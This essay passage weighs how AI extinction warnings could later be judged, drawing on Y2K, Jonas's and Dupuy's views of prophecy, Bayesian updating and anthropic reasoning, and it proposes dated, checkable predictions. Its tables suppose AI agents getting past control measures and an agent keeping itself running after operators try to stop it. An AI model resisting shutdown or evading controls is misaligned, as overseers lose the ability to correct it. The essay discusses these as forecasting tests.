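New evidence could help here, because the two sides mostly want the same things. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyze the arguments about AI in interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Guests who argued about AI companions more often disagreed about values and about what counts as real human connection.

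The table lists what each view should lead people to expect over the next few years.

| What to watch | If institutions set the pace | If AI research speeds itself up |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended research by AI agents | Expert reviewers go on rejecting most of it unless people steer the work closely | Reviewers accept it, with less human help each year |
| Progress inside AI companies | Fast gains on checkable tasks, but a steady overall pace as other obstacles bind | Overall progress quickens even when spending on computing and staff does not |
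| Control of agents | Incidents become rarer as companies limit access and monitor better | Stronger models get past measures that held weaker ones |
| Forecasting and persuasion | Trained teams with good tools keep level with AI | AI pulls far ahead of them |
| Medicine, law and other regulated work | Change takes decades | Change is slow at first, then very fast |

The last row is the one most people will notice, but it is the least useful because both views allow for several years of little change in hospitals and law firms. A calm economy in 2028 would not refute the AI Futures Project, whose scenario begins inside a few companies. The first three rows could provide evidence earlier, but those companies hold much of it. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests of AI research with each generation of models, which will let outsiders follow the first row. For the second and third,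 outsiders depend largely on what the companies choose to show evaluators such as METR.

The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83 (lower is better), and the experts will again have been more accurate about the speed of AI progress.

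## Why a later verdict on the warnings could mislead

Brier scores, which measure the accuracy of forecasts, work for people who make many of them. The warning that AI could kill everyone is a single forecast, and in 2036 people will be tempted to judge it by whether anything happened. If nothing has happened, that might be because people heeded the warning, or because a real risk happened not to materialize. If everyone had died, nobody would be left to record that the warning was right. A smaller disaster could mislead too, because a vague warning fits almost any disaster.

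### The Y2K bug

Early programmers stored only the last two digits of each year because memory was expensive, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s people feared that payrolls, banks and public services would fail together, with each failure causing others. They worried first about old mainframes, then also about the chips in lifts, vehicles, safes and production lines. A small minority expected civilisation to collapse.

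*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites a US Commerce Department estimate of about $100 billion for American spending on the problem and a *Newsweek* journalist's estimate of $500 billion worldwide. When the date changed, hundreds of things went wrong, but very few of them mattered. The committee's list, which it could not fully verify, includes 800 slot machines that shut down in Delaware, $50 million of Medicare payments that arrived a day late, and a failed boiler pump that cut off heating for 8,900 people in the Russian far east. An American satellite intelligence system also failed.

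The Australian economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that most of the money was wasted. His best evidence comes from countries that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. In September 1999 the Senate committee expressed concern about breakdowns in Italy, Russia and China, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. None of these countries suffered serious disruption.

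The committee admitted it was surprised and offered several explanations. Countries that started late had done a great deal in the last two months of 1999, using tools and experience from those that started early. Multinational companies had repaired their foreign operations, and many organisations had extra staff on duty or switched to working by hand. Some had turned their computers' clocks back. There were also more failures than governments admitted. Thirty-two countries officially reported no incidents, although news services had reported some in many of them. In Italy, court computers failed in Naples and Venice, and a court in Bari lost its 1999 data. The committee's chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

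Quiggin replies that if the danger lay in vast numbers of devices that somebody had to check one by one, latecomers could hardly have borrowed that work from the United States, and that if borrowing did work, Australia could have done it too. The first point is a good argument against the fear about chips. The second is weaker, because somebody had to develop the tools before anyone could borrow them.

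The committee was judging a campaign it had helped to lead, and Quiggin was defending a view he had published in 1999, so both had a stake in the verdict. But they disagree less than they seem to. Quiggin accepts that organisations should have worked hard on their most critical systems, but he objects to repairing almost everything else in advance instead of waiting to see what broke. The warning about old financial and government computers therefore looks largely self-defeating, since people made the repairs that prevented the harm. The warning about chips was mostly a false alarm. Projections were that 2–3% of chips would fail, but tests in late 1999 pointed to 0.001%.

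Quiggin writes in *Y2K* that hardly anyone has changed their mind in the 25 years since, partly because almost nobody evaluated the spending. Australia's official account of a programme it said had cost A$12 billion was 17 pages long.

Such a dispute about AI would be even harder to settle. Quiggin could use Italy as a comparison. If most AI companies slowed down and no catastrophe followed, the comparison would be the companies that hadn't, but just one of them might be enough to cause a catastrophe for everyone.

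Y2K is also weak evidence that alarm about AI will lead to overspending. Managers risked almost nothing by repairing too much, but they risked blame and lawsuits if they skipped the repairs and something broke. An AI company, by contrast, loses customers and researchers to its rivals if it is too cautious.

### Prophecies made to fail

The philosopher Hans Jonas defended people who give such warnings. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," he wrote, so it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists later because things had turned out well. "To have been wrong may have been their merit." According to the introduction to his *The Heuristics of Fear*, he hoped to be a "Cassandra in reverse", whose warnings people would believe and so keep from coming true.

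The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy quotes Jonas's defence and builds on it in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. Dupuy thinks people often fail to act on a danger because they don't believe what they already know, so more information won't help. He retells a parable by Günther Anders in which Noah, tired of warning people who ignore him, puts on mourning clothes and goes into the city. When the crowd asks who has died, Noah tells them that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help build the ark, "so that it may become false".

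In the parable, Noah moves people by treating the flood as certain, but if they respond well enough, his prediction will turn out to be false. In a later essay, *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), Dupuy points out that ordinary forecasts avoid this problem. The French traffic service Bison Futé announces how bad the roads will be if drivers keep to their plans, and nobody says the forecast was wrong when drivers leave earlier and the roads stay clear. A prophet, however, claims to announce the one future that will happen.

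Dupuy looks for a prediction that still comes true after people have reacted to it, which he calls a "fixed point". For a catastrophe, this means announcing that people will avoid the disaster, but only narrowly, so that it stays frightening enough to keep them careful. His model is the Cold War, when the world came close to nuclear war dozens of times. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, concluded that the world had been lucky. Dupuy suggests that the scares may also have protected people by preventing complacency.

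Dupuy is harsh about prophets who leave no way out. The French politician Yves Cochet wrote in 2019 that the collapse of globalised society was certain around 2030, give or take a few years, and that people could now change its course only marginally. Dupuy argues that such predictions make people give up, much as blind optimism does, and so make a catastrophe more likely.

A conditional warning, like the traffic forecast, is probably enough for AI, without the fixed point. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional claim in its title, so it would not be proved wrong if nobody built superintelligence. Yudkowsky's description of survival as unattainable is closer to Cochet's position.

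An obvious weakness of Jonas's defence is that any false prophet can use it. His word "may" matters because the defence applies only if people responded to the warning in time and their response could have prevented the harm. The ozone warning meets both conditions, but Ehrlich's famine forecast doesn't, because his book did not prompt the work that raised harvests.

### What one quiet decade can show

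Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change an estimate. It can be written as:

probability after the evidence = probability before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence overall)

Suppose someone thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is equally likely to be 10%, close to Hubinger's starting estimate, or 0.1%. The decade then passes without a catastrophe. The chance of that was 90% if the risk was 10%, and 99.9% if it was 0.1%, an average of 94.95%. The probability that the risk was 10% therefore falls from 50% to 50% × (90 ÷ 94.95), or about 47%.

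Ten years without a catastrophe have therefore moved them by less than three percentage points. If the risk stayed the same in every decade, it would take about 280 such years to bring the first view down to 5%. A single catastrophe that left survivors would raise the first view from 50% to 99%.

Most people who fear superintelligence expect the danger to come when someone builds it, so they don't think the risk is the same every decade. Suppose both views agree that there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within the decade, so the 10% risk comes from a one-in-five chance of catastrophe if it arrives. If nobody builds it, the quiet decade is no evidence about which view is right, and the probability of the first view stays at 50%. If somebody does and everyone survives, that probability only drops to about 44%.

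A decade without catastrophe counts much more against confident warnings than against cautious ones. Suppose we give even odds to two views, one that warns of catastrophe within the decade and one that sees no risk. If the first view puts the risk at 50%, a quiet decade lowers its probability from 50% to 33%. If it puts the risk at 95%, its probability falls to about 5%. So people who give a high chance of catastrophe by a stated year can be discredited if that year passes without one, while those who give 10% mostly can't. This is no reason to prefer the lower figure, but people who give it need some other test that could prove them wrong.

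### Disasters that leave no witnesses

People can study past disasters only if somebody survived them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that survivors' records therefore make the deadliest disasters look rarer than they are. "Anthropic" in the title means "relating to humans" and doesn't refer to the AI company.

In the paper's example, there is a 50% chance that a supervolcano erupts during a certain period, and a 10% chance that humanity survives an eruption. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also survive on the 500 planets with no eruption. Of the 550 planets with survivors, 50, or about 9%, would have an eruption in their past. Historians on those 550 planets would put the chance of an eruption at 9% when it was 50%, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive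 an eruption, no planet with survivors would have one on record, however common eruptions were.

Ćirković and colleagues argue that the Earth's survival of cosmic rays doesn't show that particle colliders are safe, because even if such collisions could destroy planets, people would always find themselves on a planet that had escaped. They prefer a calculation based on when planets formed. Its result is also reassuring, as it suggests that the worst kind of physics disaster happens less than once in a billion years in our galaxy.

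In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks that the correction is a mistake, because long survival is itself evidence that deadly events are rare. With the same 10% chance of surviving each eruption, humanity is about 170 times as likely to last through ten periods if the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11 as it is if the chance is 1 in 2. Thomas shows that this evidence lowers the estimate by as much as the missing disasters should raise it, so over a long record the observed frequency is a good guide.

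Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety. Unlike any human, she could have seen life there end, but she has the same evidence about volcanoes as people on Earth, so it would be odd for her estimate to differ from theirs. He concedes that a full analysis depends on disputed questions about how people should reason from their own existence. His argument is still the more convincing one, because an estimate should depend on the evidence people have, even if they could not have had any other.

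The dispute makes little difference to AI, which has no long record to correct. Ćirković and colleagues are mainly concerned with natural hazards, since deep history reveals little about man-made ones. In the example of the 10% and 0.1% views, someone who accepted their argument would treat survival as no evidence and still give the 10% view a 50% chance of being right, while someone who accepted Thomas's would lower that to 47%.

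A more important problem is that anyone alive to judge an extinction warning will find that it has not come true, whether the risk was 0.1% or 90%. Near misses leave witnesses, but people can interpret such events in two ways, as they do with the near misses of the Cold War and now the July break-ins.

### Warnings that fit anything

In 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the people responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The attack never came, but the phrase was vague enough to have looked reasonable either way.

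Several AI warnings are worded so that later events may not settle whether they were right. Altman expected superhuman persuasion to lead to "very strange outcomes", a phrase that could fit events in almost any decade. Coxon said that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, which one listener might take to mean more break-ins like July's and another the fall of governments. Amodei gave a date, but he warned of a swarm of agents *capable* of seizing the internet. The swarm might never use that ability, so an uneventful 2027 would not prove him wrong. Sceptics' claims are also hard to test when they say only that the dire warnings are exaggerated.

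People also tend to misremember their own predictions, which makes the problem worse. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. When later asked to recall their answers, the students tended to remember giving higher chances than they had to things they believed had happened. People who worried vaguely about AI in 2026 will probably remember predicting whatever goes wrong.

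### Rules to fix now

A fair judge of a warning would first ask what the person giving it could have known at the time. The Senate committee defended the Y2K spending this way, saying that the evidence from 1998 and early 1999 had justified it. That is a reasonable defence of the early spending on chips, when projections put the failure rate at 2–3%, but it does not cover work on chips at the end of 1999. By then, tests had cut the projected rate more than a thousandfold, and 1 January and 9 September, two dates on which people had predicted failures, had passed without serious trouble. Likewise, someone who put the risk from AI at 10% in 2026 should be judged on the evidence available then, but anyone who repeats the figure in 2030 should also account for the evidence from the four years since.

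The other rule is to write down in advance what would count for and against a warning. A useful statement includes an event, a date and a source for checking whether the event happened. It should also include what people could do to prevent the event, so that nobody can falsely claim afterwards that it was prevented. The table lists three proposed statements of this kind. The third tests Amodei's forecast about jobs, and the other two cover steps on the way to a loss of control.

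| Statement | What would count for the warning | What would count against it | What could spoil the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By 31 December 2027**, an AI agent in ordinary use will keep itself running for at least a day after its operators try to stop it, without anyone having told it to. | A case confirmed by the developer, METR or a government institute | No such case, although outside evaluators could see the companies' incident records | Companies hide cases, or add new shutdown controls because of the warnings |
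| **By 31 December 2028**, expert reviewers who don't know who wrote a paper will accept research done by AI agents alone as often as research by people. | Equal acceptance rates in a blind trial | Reviewers still reject most of the agents' papers | Agents learn to please reviewers without doing better research |
| **By 31 May 2030**, unemployment in the United States will reach 10%. | A monthly official figure of 10% or more, with the steepest rises in jobs that AI can do | No monthly figure as high as 10% | A recession or pandemic, such as the one that pushed the rate above 14% in April 2020 |

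People on each side should also write down how likely they think each event is. Suppose a worried person gives the first statement a 40% chance, a sceptic gives it 5%, and an observer starts by giving each a 50% chance of being right. If the event happens, Bayes' rule raises the observer's probability that the worried person is right to 89%. If it doesn't, that probability falls to 39%. A year without the event would therefore be stronger evidence against the worried person than a decade without extinction would be against a 10% warning.

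Those percentages are only illustrations. The second statement tests how fast AI improves, not whether it is dangerous. The first is the most informative about danger, but checking it depends on outsiders being able to see what happens inside the companies. If evaluators still lack that access at the end of 2027, the absence of a reported case should count for very little.
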